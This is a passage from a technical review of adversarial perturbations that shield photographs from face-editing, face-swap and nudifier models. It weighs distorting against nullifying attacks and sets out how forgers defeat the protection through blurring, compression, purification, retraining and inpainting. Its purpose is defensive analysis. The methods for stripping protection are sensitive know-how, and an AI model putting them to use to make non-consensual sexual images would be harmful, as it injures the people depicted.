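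A clear warning may be enough to protect someone shown in a false news picture, but it does little for someone shown in a fake nude, because it affects only whether viewers believe the picture and can leave both the face and the naked body visible. Kugler and Pace's finding on labelled pornographic deepfakes gives little reason to expect a label inside the picture to do much better. A pattern dense enough to cover the body would help, but almost entirely by hiding the body rather than by warning viewers.

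A warning may have one legal advantage over a smear. Under the proposed DEFIANCE Act, labels don't affect whether an image counts as a forgery, so a court might also disregard a warning in the picture and judge the fake as if the warning weren't there. That argument doesn't apply to a smear that spoils the realism.

### Recognition without a face

Hiding the face matters more in a fake nude than in a real one. The translation model has invented the body, so the face is the main part of the picture that comes from the real person. Without it, a stranger who sees the image has little reason to connect it with anyone, and a face search is much less likely to lead to a name. This would help a lot if someone were worried about a future employer finding the image.

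People who know the person need much less information to recognise them. A nudifier removes the clothes but may leave the hair, jewellery, tattoos, pose and bedroom wall unchanged. The protected photograph is usually online as well, so anyone who has seen it can match the background. A forger can also write the person's name under the image.

Hiding the face helps less in the situations where fake nudes do much of their harm. A pupil who shares one with a class usually says who it is supposed to be, and the class may know the original photograph. The ruined face lets the target deny the picture, but denial helps only with people who might have believed it. If the body is intact, the target still has to live with classmates passing around a nude with the target's name attached.

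ID-Guard can destroy a face only if the translator redraws it, as the translators in its tests do when they change someone's age or gender. A nudifier that repaints only the body copies the face from the protected photograph. That photograph is designed to look normal, so the copied face does too. To hide it, the protector would have to alter the face visibly before publishing, but most people who post a portrait want their friends to recognise them.

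## Can the forger remove or avoid the distortion?

Most of the results so far apply to a forger who runs the protected photograph once through the expected translator and keeps whatever comes out. A real forger can process the photograph before translating it, use a translator that resists the perturbation, or repair the damaged fake.

### Blurring the photograph first

A perturbation consists largely of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which blurring averages out. Ruiz and colleagues found that a light blur can make the perturbation useless without spoiling the fake, unless the protector expected blurring.

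A protector who knows the exact blur can treat the blur and the translator as one network and compute the gradient through both. Even then, a single-step attack disrupted only 37.6% of StarGAN's outputs, down from 100% without blur. PGD with ten steps disrupted 89.2%, but the damage was much lighter than without blur. The mean squared error fell from 0.981 to 0.133, so the typical pixel error fell from about 126 brightness levels to 46. On RelGAN, an error of about that size on the face left the person recognisable.

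Protectors rarely know which blur to expect, so Ruiz and colleagues also developed a spread-spectrum attack. It cycles through a list of blurs, accounting for one at each step. The usual alternative averages over the whole list at every step. With K kinds of blur, averaging takes about K times as long, and it worked about equally well overall. The spread-spectrum attack did better than averaging against heavy Gaussian blur but worse against box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it. Both methods did far better than ignoring the blur.

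### Compression and resizing

Blurring takes a deliberate decision, but photographs get compressed and resized all the time, often by the platform that hosts them. Protection can therefore fail before a forger has done anything. The general reply is to plan for such processing:

maximise the average of L(G(T(x + η)), G(x)) over the likely treatments T

Here T is whatever happens to the photograph before translation. DF-RAP, a 2024 method from some of the researchers behind ID-Guard, uses an approximation of JPEG compression as T. The survey *Image Privacy Protection* (2024) describes a defence of this kind, in which a model learns to imitate a social network's compression and then guides the choice of perturbation.

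Qu and colleagues tested several attacks on StarGAN, and all of them weakened as compression and blur increased. Adding DF-RAP's training strategy to ID-Guard made it so much more resistant to compression that they had to plot the results on a logarithmic scale. The addition increased training computation by only about 5%. However, the test measured error on the face, not whether anyone could still recognise the person.

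Attacks that better survive processing usually do less damage to begin with. Baek and colleagues measured how much of each attack's effect remained after compression, blur and two kinds of noise, averaging over several measures of damage. On StarGAN, plain PGD kept 70% of its effect, DF-RAP 80%, and a blur-resistant version of Ruiz and colleagues' attack 85%. But before processing, PGD caused a mean squared error of 1.37, against 0.27 for DF-RAP and 0.30 for the blur-resistant attack. If the same percentages applied to squared error alone, PGD would still do over three times as much damage as either after processing.

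A high percentage can also mean little when the original distortion was slight. NullSwap kept 98% of its effect on StarGAN, but it had done hardly any visible damage to begin with.

*Anti-Forgery* did worst of the seven methods on this measure, at 63%, although its designers meant it to survive processing. It changes a photograph's colours but not its brightness. JPEG normally stores colour more coarsely than brightness, which may be part of the reason, though the benchmark doesn't test this. *Anti-Forgery* also did the most initial damage to StarGAN's output, so there was more damage to remove.

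All of this concerns one treatment at a time, but a photograph that someone saves, sends and reposts goes through several in a row. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* They protected 100 celebrity portraits against StarGAN, compressed and then shrank them, and compared the resulting fakes with fakes from the unprotected originals.

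DF-RAP is an important case because it was designed to withstand compression. Before processing, fakes made from photographs it protected typically differed from normal fakes by 58 brightness levels. After processing, the difference was 11 levels, well below the 29 that correspond to the usual threshold for a disrupted image. Some of those 11 levels may reflect detail that the photographs lost in shrinking. DF-RAP held up fairly well against compression alone, so training for one treatment evidently didn't prepare it for two in sequence.

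The same test is much less informative about *Anti-Forgery*. Its fakes differed from the normal ones by only about 16 levels before any processing, so there was little protection to remove. Baek and colleagues measured about 160 levels for the same method on the same translator, so the two groups must have run it very differently. Sun and colleagues' result for it is therefore weak evidence of what processing does to a strong attack.

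Sun and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for why protection is so fragile. Compression and resizing preserve what people notice in a picture and alter details they don't notice, and an invisible perturbation has to consist of those details. The protector could make the pattern stronger or coarser so that more of it survives, but that would make it easier to see, and few people want to post a portrait with visible blotches.

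### Cleaning the photograph

If ordinary processing isn't enough, a forger can try purification, which uses software to remove the perturbation and restore the picture. An early example, *MagDR* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021), combined a detector for protected photographs with a tool that restores them. After restoration, the fakes had a structural similarity of 0.88 to the normal fakes, on a scale where 1 means identical, and a typical pixel difference of about 5 levels. Two other cleaning methods, which randomly alter the photograph, failed, leaving a similarity below 0.1.

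Sun and colleagues tried four newer purifiers on photographs protected with DF-RAP. Three of them, including their own, reduced the typical difference from 58 levels to 12 or 13. The fourth, GridPure, left it at 47. The identity similarity between the resulting fake and the normal one was 0.42 with GridPure, compared with 0.86 with Sun and colleagues' own purifier. So DF-RAP stops some purifiers, but that helps little if the forger can try another.

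None of the four had a lower pixel error than compressing and shrinking the photograph, which left an error of 11 levels. Sun and colleagues' own purifier did slightly better than that on two measures of how the picture looks, probably because it restores some sharpness. A forger therefore gains little from specialist software against this defence on StarGAN. Needing such software wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, since their purifier takes about 1.3 seconds per photograph on a single graphics card.

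Protectors can design perturbations to withstand purification, as they do for blur. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports perturbations that remain effective after purification. However, it assumes full access to the forger's models and concerns diffusion models, not GAN translators.

### Retraining the translator

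A developer can make the translator itself resistant instead of cleaning every photograph. In adversarial training, the developer trains the network to produce normal fakes from protected photographs. Ruiz and colleagues introduced this method for GANs in the same 2020 paper that proposed the attack. In one version they used protected photographs to train only the generator, and in another they also used them to train the discriminator. They then attacked the retrained StarGAN with full knowledge of its weights and of any blur.

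| StarGAN's resistance | Disrupted, single step | Disrupted, PGD | Mean squared error, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.981 |
| Blur | 37.6% | 89.2% | 0.133 |
| Generator training | 15.6% | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| Generator and discriminator training | 17.2% | 87.6% | 0.136 |
| Generator training and blur | 21.6% | 61.2% | 0.099 |
| Generator and discriminator training, and blur | 10.4% | 37.2% | 0.062 |

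Retraining alone removes about 86% of the damage as measured by the error, although almost nine in ten of the outputs attacked with PGD still count as disrupted. Retraining and blur together bring the average error close to the threshold of 0.05, even though the protector in this test has more information than anyone would have in practice.

Qu and colleagues retrained their translators while ID-Guard's perturbation generator kept adapting, so each translator was trained against a changing attack. The results for RelGAN were much stronger than any in the table. None of the five disturbances they tried pushed the error on the face above the threshold. The strongest, the C&W attack, caused an error of 0.983 on the ordinary RelGAN but only 0.002 on the retrained one.

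The advance is less clear for StarGAN. The remaining error of 0.141 under PGD is almost the same as the 0.136 that Ruiz and colleagues reached in 2020, although one figure covers the face and the other the whole picture. The identity similarity between the distorted fake and the normal one rose from 0.004 to 0.712, which is more worrying for the person shown. Retraining undid most of what the attack had done to hide the face, though some visible damage remained.

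These distances compare each retrained translator's output with its own normal fakes, so they don't show whether retraining made those fakes worse. A forger who retrains a translator to resist the attack might have to accept poorer pictures.

Few individual forgers would go to this trouble. As Qu and colleagues point out, retraining takes a lot of computing power and skill, while ready-made models are free to download. The operator of a nudifier could justify the effort more easily, because retraining once would serve every customer. Operators have little reason to do it while hardly anyone protects their photographs, but that would change if protection became common and customers started to complain about distorted pictures.

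A forger can also avoid the perturbation without trying, by using a translator that the protector didn't plan for. Even retraining StarGAN from a different random seed weakened ID-Guard considerably.

### When the protected pictures become training data

Face-swapping software poses a special problem because the forger usually trains it on pictures of the person in the video. If those pictures are protected, the network may learn to work despite the perturbation. Segalis and Galili (2020) designed the attack in *OGAN* to remain effective after such training.

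OGAN assigns each frame of a video its own small rotation and shift. It then trains a perturbation generator against a face-swapping network that keeps learning from the protected frames. In the resulting fake video, the swapped face jitters from one frame to the next. The perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255.

Their score is the proportional increase in the change between consecutive frames, so 0.061 means 6.1% more change than in an ordinary fake. They compared OGAN with the distorting attack of Yeh and colleagues:

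| Face-swapping network | Distorting attack | OGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the protected frames | 0.270 | 0.184 |
| Trained with them, 200,000 steps | 0.019 | 0.061 |
| Trained with them, 500,000 steps | 0.021 | 0.054 |

Including the protected frames in the training data removed 93% of the distorting attack's effect and about two-thirds of OGAN's. Longer training weakened both attacks only slightly more. Segalis and Galili describe the remaining jitter as highly noticeable and count both attacks as successful, but the tests used one video of one person and no panel of viewers. On another face-swapping network, the ordinary distorting attack survived training slightly better than OGAN, scoring 0.159 against 0.149.

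The result has limited relevance to fake nudes made from photographs. A translator such as StarGAN learns from a general collection of faces and doesn't need retraining for each person, so the protected photograph would normally not be in its training data. Jitter is also invisible in a still picture. The experiment does show that some perturbations still work after a network has been trained on them, so retraining doesn't necessarily defeat every defence.

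### Repairing the damaged fake

A forger can edit a distorted fake. The crudest method is to crop out a damaged background. Inpainting, in which a network fills in damaged areas using the rest of the picture, can repair the face. Qu and colleagues ran distorted fakes through two face-inpainting networks and measured how much the repaired faces differed from the intended ones.

| Attack and translator | Face error before repair | After network A | After network B |
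|---|---|---|---|
| ID-Guard on StarGAN | 0.592 | 0.389 | 0.481 |
| ID-Guard on FPGAN | 0.635 | 0.344 | 0.372 |
| ID-Guard on RelGAN | 0.404 | 0.218 | 0.150 |
| ID-Guard on AGGAN | 0.298 | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| ID-Guard on HiSD | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.058 |
| Ruiz and colleagues' StarGAN attack on HiSD | 0.004 | 0.053 | 0.017 |

Repair reduced ID-Guard's damage by between a fifth and almost three-quarters, but every result stayed above 0.05. Qu and colleagues think ID-Guard resists repair because the damage is widespread and inpainting needs intact areas to work from. That explanation fits StarGAN, where the face remained badly distorted.

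It fits HiSD less well. The fake in the last row was almost undamaged to begin with, and network A raised its error to 0.053. Inpainting evidently introduces errors, since it replaces parts of the face with plausible substitutes. The error of 0.076 that remained for ID-Guard on HiSD may therefore come mostly from the repair network and not from surviving protection. A face can differ from the intended one by 0.05 or more and still look normal.

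If the attack has destroyed someone's features, a repair network has to invent new ones, so the repaired face may look normal but not like the original person. That would make the fake more believable while still hiding the person's identity. Qu and colleagues report only the pixel error after repair, which doesn't show how often this happens. They also repaired only faces, so their results don't show how well repair would work on a damaged fake nude.

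### The forger moves last

The protector may be able to counter each of the forger's methods, but has to choose how before publishing the photograph. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies the consequences of this constraint for Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that perturb photographs so that companies can't use them to train face-recognition systems. Fawkes had over 500,000 downloads.

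Both tools failed against newer technology within a year. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and didn't work against a recognition method published in March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021 and failed against a recogniser built on an OpenAI model released that month. A company that had already collected the protected photographs could wait for a better method and apply it to them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no real arms race, because a new perturbation doesn't protect pictures already collected.

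The argument doesn't automatically apply to translators, because Fawkes and LowKey corrupt training data, whereas a distorting attack disrupts a trained network when it processes the photograph. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that such attacks usually favour whoever adds the perturbation, because that person can study a fixed network and adapt to it. But someone who protects a photograph today can't study the translator that a forger will download next year, so in this respect the protector is as badly placed as a user of Fawkes.

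In another respect, the protector is worse off against a forger than against a face-recognition company. The company needs pictures that reliably identify someone, but the forger needs only one usable photograph, which can be an old, unprotected one.

Visible distortion makes the timing problem worse, because the forger can see that the attempt failed. Software can detect the distortion too. Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks partly for damage in areas the edit should have left unchanged, and on face editing it identified PGD-protected photographs almost perfectly. The researchers say that distorting attacks are easy to detect because they fill the output with meaningless patterns, and they expect future attacks to produce more natural-looking results.

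A success rate for one attempt can therefore be misleading. Suppose that a protected photograph has a 90% chance of defeating any given tool, and that the tools fail independently. The chance that it defeats all of ten tools is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real tools share weaknesses, so the actual chance would probably be higher than 35%, but a forger who tries all ten still has much better odds than the 10% chance of succeeding with one.

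Secrecy might help the protector a little. A developer can use a public protection tool to generate as many training examples as needed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a recogniser this way to withstand Fawkes and LowKey. They suggest that secret randomness, different for each user, might prevent this, but say that designing such a tool is an open problem. Secret randomness also would not stop a forger who waits for better technology.

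Like Baek and colleagues, they warn of a false sense of security. People who trust the protection may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, which leaves them more exposed than they would be without the tool.

Still, waiting hurts forgers in a way it doesn't hurt a face-recognition company, which can use a ten-year-old portrait to identify someone today. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate this week may try one app, get a distorted image and lose interest. The protection will then have worked, even if next year's app could defeat it. How often that happens depends on how persistent forgers are, which none of these experiments measured.

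## Does cancelling the edit protect better than distorting it?

A nullifying attack is meant to make the translator return the original photograph. If it works against a nudifier, the forger gets back the clothed photograph that was already online. It then doesn't matter whether viewers believe the picture or recognise the face, so a successful attack would avoid most of the problems with distortion. But it is hard to cancel enough of the edit and to compute the perturbation without the translator's weights.

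### A fixed target

The protector wants to

minimise L(G(x + η), x), while changing no pixel value by more than ε

A distorting attack can push the output in any direction away from the normal fake, and has no natural stopping point. A nullifying attack pushes the output toward one particular picture, and its loss is zero when the output matches that picture.

With squared distance, the nullifying attack's gradient at a trial picture x* is 2Jᵀ(G(x*) − x), where G(x*) − x is what the translator has changed. This difference isn't zero at the start, so the attack doesn't need random noise to begin. It is also largest where the edit is. If a translator recolours the hair and copies everything else, nearly all the difference is in the hair, and the attack concentrates there without anyone marking the region. A distorting attack can raise its score by distorting the wallpaper, but a nullifying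 attack gains nothing from wallpaper that the translator has copied correctly.

The attack can also overshoot if the budget is too large. When Yeh and colleagues tried a range of budgets in 2020, a small perturbation was enough to keep the smile in a portrait that the translator would have made frown, but larger budgets moved the output away from the original again. Even at a budget of 0.495, the smile remained and they judged the picture quality acceptable.

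### The 2020 similarity scores

To measure nullification, Yeh and colleagues defined a similarity score:

score = (log E)² / (log R · log P) − 1, or 0 if that is negative

E is the squared distance between the normal fake and the original photograph, so it measures the size of the edit. R is the distance that remains between the output and the original after the attack, and P is the size of the perturbation. These are the average scores over 50 runs, with full access to each translator:

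| Loss used for the attack | Smile to frown | Black to blond | Hair to bald | Adding glasses | Blond, pix2pix | Blond, pix2pixHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullifying | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Original discriminator | 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Newly trained discriminator | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Distorting | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The nullifying loss scored highest on every translator, but the sizes of the scores are misleading. Its score on the smile translator was almost zero, although the example portrait kept the smile. That translator makes only a small edit, so E is small and undoing the edit adds little to the score.

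The formula can also give a positive score to an attack that fails, although Yeh and colleagues state that an attack scores 0 unless it leaves the output closer to the original than the normal fake would be. Suppose the normal fake is at a squared distance of 10,000 from the original, the perturbed image at 1,000 and the final output at 100,000. The base-10 logarithms are 4, 3 and 5, so the score is 16/15 − 1, or about 0.07. The attack has made the squared distance from the original ten times larger, yet it scores slightly higher than the distorting attack did on blond hair.

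### Translating the result again

If a nullifying attack worked perfectly, the translator would output the original photograph without the perturbation, and the forger could run that unprotected copy through the same translator again.

Yeh and colleagues tested repeated translation on one portrait by passing the nullified output from the smile translator back through that translator four times in a row. The person never frowned, but small flaws built up and made the picture worse with each pass.

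The same translator does make the clean portrait frown, so the nullified copy must still contain something that blocks the edit. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* describes how CycleGAN generators hide information in faint noise. A network that has learned to carry faint patterns from input to output might carry the protective one too. No one has tested this explanation, and a single portrait with a small edit is weak evidence. The test also didn't include blurring or compressing the output before the next pass, which a forger would probably try.

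### One perturbation for several edits

When Yeh and colleagues computed a single perturbation against all four of their CycleGANs, only the distorting version became weaker. The nullifying version made all four models return such similar images that the paper shows only one.

They attribute this to the shared target. Another possible reason is that the edits are in different places. Cancelling the glasses mostly requires changes around the eyes, and cancelling the blond hair requires changes further up, so the two needn't require conflicting changes to the same pixels.

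This matters to someone who doesn't know which edit to expect. But the comparison relies on example pictures, without scores, and all four networks share one design. The protector also had all their weights, so the comparison doesn't show that the perturbation would work on a different network.

### Identity attacks on GANimation

Ruiz and colleagues ran a similar test on GANimation, the expression editor with an attention mask. They called it an identity attack, after the mathematical identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They used a budget of 0.05, a quarter of Yeh and colleagues' default even before adjusting for the different pixel scales.

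| Perturbation computed for | Average squared distance between input and output | Share of the normal edit |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0215 | 100% |
| The wrong expression | 0.000309 | 1.4% |
| All expressions in rotation | 0.0000802 | 0.4% |
| All expressions jointly | 0.0000167 | 0.1% |
| The right expression | 0.0000473 | 0.2% |

Even when computed for the wrong expression, the cancelling attack removed over 98% of the edit, measured by squared distance. A distorting attack computed for the wrong expression, with the same budget and number of steps, disrupted fewer than half of GANimation's outputs.

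GANimation's attention mask, which limits the damage from a distorting attack, probably makes a nullifying attack easier. The nullifying attack only has to make the mask exclude the whole image from editing, so that GANimation copies its input, and a perturbation that does this for one expression may well do it for others. If so, nullifying should also work well on other editors that repaint only part of a picture, including nudifiers that select the area automatically. It would work less well if the forger marks the body by hand, because the perturbation couldn't change that mask.

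In *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations*, the same group then repeated the attack without access to the network. They counted an attack as successful when the squared distance between output and original fell to 0.005, where they could no longer notice the edit. They ran 3,000 attacks, on 1,000 portraits with three expressions each. SimBA, the pixel-by-pixel method, needed 551 queries on average. Reusing patterns from earlier attacks lowered the average to 393, with a success rate of 98.6%, and about half of the portraits needed fewer than 20 queries.

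Collecting those patterns took 83,952 queries, so the method reduces the total number of queries only after about 530 attacks. The low counts may be largely due to GANimation's mask, since Yeh and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many queries for the translators they attacked a year later.

### How LaS-GSA cancels an edit by queries

In 2021 Yeh and colleagues proposed the Limit-Aware Self-Guiding Gradient Sliding Attack, or LaS-GSA, for the black-box setting. It has four parts.

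The first part estimates the gradient by adding random patterns to the photograph, subtracting them and comparing the outputs, as one of the query-based attacks on StarGAN did. With q patterns, each called u, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/q) Σ [L(x* + δu) − L(x* − δu)] / 2δ · u

where δ is the size of the test change and L is the nullifying loss. The protector then moves the photograph so as to reduce the loss.

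The second part of LaS-GSA scales the random patterns so that pixels with less room to move receive smaller changes. With the budget of 0.1 used here, a nearly white pixel at 0.98 can get darker by 0.1 but brighter by only 0.02. Unscaled patterns waste queries on changes that the protector will have to trim.

The third part handles steps that would exceed those limits. Ordinary gradient descent trims the excess, so the photograph changes less than intended. LaS-GSA uses the remaining length to continue along the boundary in the direction the trimmed step took. This "sliding" needs no extra queries because it doesn't depend on the translator's response.

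The fourth part uses the translator's output to estimate the gradient's direction. The true gradient is proportional to Jᵀa, where a is the unwanted change, G(x*) − x. The protector can't compute Jᵀ without the weights, but can measure Ja by adding a small multiple of a to the photograph and seeing how the output changes. If J is nearly diagonal, it is close to Jᵀ, so Ja points in roughly the right direction. LaS-GSA tilts its random patterns towards Ja by an amount that depends on how reliable this estimate appears to be.

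Yeh and colleagues tested the method on three CycleGANs, using 100 photographs for each and at most 100,000 queries per photograph. The percentages are success rates, and the figures in brackets are average numbers of queries.

| Method | Black to blond hair | Adding glasses | Blue to red shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaS-GSA | 85% (42,917) | 95% (40,298) | 40% (79,934) |
| Random patterns only | 71% (53,237) | 88% (58,049) | 23% (85,969) |
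| Random patterns guided by an imitation translator | 69% (51,330) | 78% (81,580) | 23% (80,463) |
| Square-shaped changes | 23% (87,196) | 40% (60,194) | 25% (80,778) |

The translator's own response was the most useful addition. On hair colour, it raised the success rate of random patterns from 71% to 81%. Sliding alone raised it to 76%, and the two together raised it to 84%. Scaling the patterns to fit the limits added one more success per 100 photographs. Guidance from an imitation translator didn't help, even though it had the same design as the target.

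The shirt translator gave by far the worst result of the three. It was the closest to a nudifier and the only one that worked on full-body pictures. Even in the successful examples Yeh and colleagues chose to show, some of the cloth stayed dark purple instead of returning to blue.

There are at least two possible reasons for the low rate. Turning a bright red shirt back to blue may take more change than the budget allows, in which case a protector with full access would fail too. Or the estimated gradients may have been too inaccurate to find the needed change within 100,000 queries. A nullifying attack with full access to the shirt translator would show which explanation is right, but Yeh and colleagues don't report one. Until someone runs that test, 40% is only the result for this particular method and may not be the limit of how well nullifying can work on clothing.

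### How much of the edit can a success leave?

LaS-GSA's success rates depend on a new measure, the nullifying score:

score = 100 × [1 − ‖G(x*) − x‖² / ‖G(x) − x‖²]

The fraction compares the output's remaining distance from the original with the size of the normal edit. A score of 100 means the translator returned the original exactly, and 0 means the output is as far from the original as the normal fake is. This is a much better measure than the 2020 score because it compares the result with the edit directly and doesn't depend on the pixel scale.

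Yeh and colleagues count a score above 75 as a success. At 75, a quarter of the squared distance remains, so the output can still be half as far from the original as the fake was. In one example, the attack reached 75 after 31,651 queries and 94 after all 100,000, which still left about a quarter of the distance.

With hair colour, half an edit might look brown, which is harmless. With a fake nude, the same score could describe very different pictures:

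- The edit could remain at half strength everywhere. The clothes would then look like a translucent layer over a naked body.
- The edit could remain at full strength in a quarter of the edited area and disappear from the rest, if every pixel had changed by the same amount. A quarter of the area is enough to expose someone's breasts or genitals completely.
- The body could be fully clothed, with the remaining distance made up of faint noise across the picture.

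Only the last would protect the person. The score can't distinguish them because it averages over the whole picture. The 0.05 rule for distortion has the same weakness.

The origin of the threshold is also unclear. According to a footnote in the 2021 paper, 50 users assessed 100 samples to set it. The footnote credits this test to the 2020 paper, but that paper uses a different score and doesn't describe any such test. The group may have run the test and never published it. In any case, a test on edits to hair and glasses couldn't establish how much of a fake nude is acceptable.

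As with distortion, a better test would check the edit itself. Against a nudifier, a photograph would count as protected only if the output showed no exposed body parts.

### What the person gains and loses

Someone who fears humiliation has good reason to prefer nullifying the edit to distorting it. Unlike a distorted fake, a nullified output gives a forger nothing new to share or mock. The face also needs no separate protection, because being recognised in one's own photograph is not shameful.

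Cancelling the edit deprives the person of the evidence of tampering that visible damage provides. A nullified output looks like an ordinary copy, so anyone who saw it would have no reason to suspect an attempted fake.

The bigger disadvantage of nullifying attacks is that when they only partly work, the result may just look like a milder edit, whereas a partly distorted fake usually shows visible damage. A partly nullified change of hair color gives a believable brunette. If the edit removes clothing, partly nullifying it could still leave the person exposed in a realistic picture, perhaps wearing a sheer top, which viewers would have less reason to doubt than a nude with green streaks.

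Nullifying may also be easier to break by accident. A distorting attack only needs to cause a large error, so it can still work after compression makes the perturbation less precise, whereas a nullifying attack has to steer the output to one particular picture. Neither of the two papers by Yeh and colleagues tests nullified photographs after compression, blurring or resizing, so it isn't known how much more fragile nullifying is.

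### Tens of thousands of requests to a nudifier

LaS-GSA needs fewer queries than the million or more that a plain search takes, but still too many to be practical. Protecting one portrait against the hair translator took an average of almost 43,000 queries. At a dollar per picture, the low end of what ISD found nudifiers charge, that would cost almost $43,000. At one second per query, it would take about 12 hours. The protector would have to repeat the process for each new photograph and each new nudifier.

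*Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations* notes that the service's operator could also detect the attack, or the query budget could run out. Tens of thousands of nearly identical uploads would be easy to spot.

With the published settings, LaS-GSA's test changes are also too small to survive in an ordinary image file, a problem neither group discusses. Each change has a total size of 0.001 spread over every pixel value, which for a 256 by 256 colour picture is about two millionths of the brightness range per value. An image file records steps of 1/255, about 1,700 times as large, so rounding would erase the change. The experiments avoid this by passing unrounded numbers directly to the network, but a website that accepts uploaded photographs doesn't allow that. A protector could use larger test changes, but the gradient estimates would become less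 accurate. SimBA's changes are large enough to survive in an image file, though the evidence that it can nullify an edit comes from GANimation.

The moral problem is worse than the cost. The nudifier returns fake nudes of the person being protected until the attack begins to work, and the operator could keep all of them. If that person is a child, the protector would be commissioning thousands of sexual images of the child, a serious crime in many countries.

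Queries make more sense for a legitimate photo app whose operator cooperates, but that operator could refuse to edit protected pictures. Against an abusive service, the protector would need a perturbation computed elsewhere that still works on the unknown translator. The four-translator experiment gives some reason to hope this is possible, but it didn't include an unfamiliar translator.

### Cancelling a face swap

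More recent work has applied nullifying to face swapping, where it doesn't need queries. A face swap takes the identity from a source picture and the body, pose and background from a target picture. In a pornographic swap, the source is usually an ordinary photograph of the victim, and the target is a picture of someone else.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *NullSwap*, argue that earlier defences achieved little by protecting the target picture, because the forger can put the victim's face on another. They also argue that a fake harms victims because people recognise them in it, more or less regardless of its quality. Their method therefore leaves the swap looking realistic but tries to give it someone else's face. This differs from Yeh and colleagues' kind of nullifying because the software still produces a fake.

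Most face-swapping programs first reduce the source face to a list of numbers that describes its identity, and Wang and colleagues' defence works by corrupting those numbers. Without using a swapping program, they train a network to alter photographs so that two face recognisers, ArcFace and FaceNet, produce the wrong numbers, while other terms in the training loss keep the picture looking the same. One recogniser can be much easier to fool than the other, so training keeps adjusting the weight given to each.

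Swaps made from protected photographs were then compared with swaps made from clean ones, using five programs. Their identity similarity, measured with ArcFace, averaged 0.33 and was below 0.4 for every program. Three earlier defences designed mainly for attribute editing left similarity at about 0.88. DF-RAP reduced it to 0.47 on SimSwap, the program it was built for, but it stayed at 0.88 or higher on three of the other four.

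When Baek and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, the results were more uneven. Their calibrated identity ratio, where 0.5 means the distance from the real person doubled, ranged from 0.21 to 0.56 across five swapping programs. The squared pixel error was never much above 0.01, so by the usual 0.05 rule the defence would have failed almost completely. That rule is the wrong test for a defence that is supposed to leave a clean picture.

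*ID-Eraser* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is one of two methods from 2026 that follow the same approach. It alters the identity numbers directly, then uses a generator to rebuild the photograph with the altered numbers. When face swaps were compared with the victim's original photograph, protection lowered the average similarity from 84 to 54 on Baidu's commercial face-matching service and from 76 to 36 on Tencent's.

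Luo and colleagues report that face recognisers identified the right person in 30% of their protected photographs, compared with 57% for NullSwap. The comparison isn't clean, because their NullSwap figures exactly match those in the original paper, but the two papers' figures for unprotected photographs differ. On actual swaps, their average ArcFace similarity of 0.55 is worse than the 0.33 reported in the NullSwap paper, though the two papers also tested different sets of swapping programs.

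*Phantom* perturbs only the face, pushing it towards a computer-generated lookalike with a slightly different identity. On celebrity portraits, face recognisers failed to match the swapped face to the victim 96% of the time for UniFace and SimSwap, and 85% for INSwapper. The best earlier methods in that comparison reached 68%, 80% and 59%, respectively. The perturbations were computed using three recognisers and tested on a fourth, so the protector didn't need to know exactly which one the forger or a search engine would use.

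Most of this evidence comes from software, which may stop recognising a face that friends would still recognise. Some of the example swaps in *NullSwap* show an obviously different person. In others, Wang and colleagues point to changes in the nose, mouth and cheeks, which might not be enough to fool a classmate. Asking a panel of people who know the victims whether they recognise them would be a much better test.

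These defences are still more promising than distortion for someone who fears a pornographic face swap. They don't need access to the forger's software, and when they work, the naked person in the picture has a stranger's face. They offer little protection against a nudifier that keeps the original face and replaces the body, because that software doesn't need to identify the face.

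## Do the same weaknesses appear with diffusion editors?

The same weaknesses mostly appear with diffusion editors. Some researchers have examined what these editors produce from protected images, which hardly anyone did with GANs, and found that the forger's edit often survives. Perturbations that ruin the output of a downloaded model also barely affect large commercial editors.

### From one pass to many steps

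A GAN translator turns a photograph into a fake in a single pass. A diffusion editor such as Stable Diffusion takes many:

1. An encoder, E, compresses the photograph x into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z₀ = E(x).
2. The editor mixes in random noise, n. At noise level t, the latent becomes zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n, where ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows.
3. A network estimates the noise in zₜ and the editor removes some of it. This repeats, often for about 50 steps.
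4. A decoder turns the cleaned latent back into a picture.

The forger's text instruction guides the third step through cross-attention, which weights the words by their relevance to each part of the picture. Some editors, including InstructPix2Pix, also take the encoded photograph as input at every denoising step. Others repaint only the area the forger has masked.

Because of the random noise, a diffusion editor can produce many different pictures from one photograph and one instruction, so a perturbation has no single "normal fake" to push away from. The forger can also type any instruction, whereas a protector facing StarGAN could list its edits in advance.

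PhotoGuard (Salman et al., 2023) was the first protection against this kind of editing, and it offers two attacks. The encoder attack pushes E(x + η) towards the latent of a different picture, so that the editor starts from the wrong image. The diffusion attack pushes the finished output towards a target such as a plain black picture, which would hide both the edit and the person. EditShield (2024) targets editors that take written instructions. It also shifts the latent, so that the editor works on a mismatched subject.

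The diffusion attack is slow because the protector has to compute gradients back through the repeated noise removal. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one graphics card, the encoder attack took about 8 seconds per picture and the diffusion attack took 311.

### When protection helps the forger

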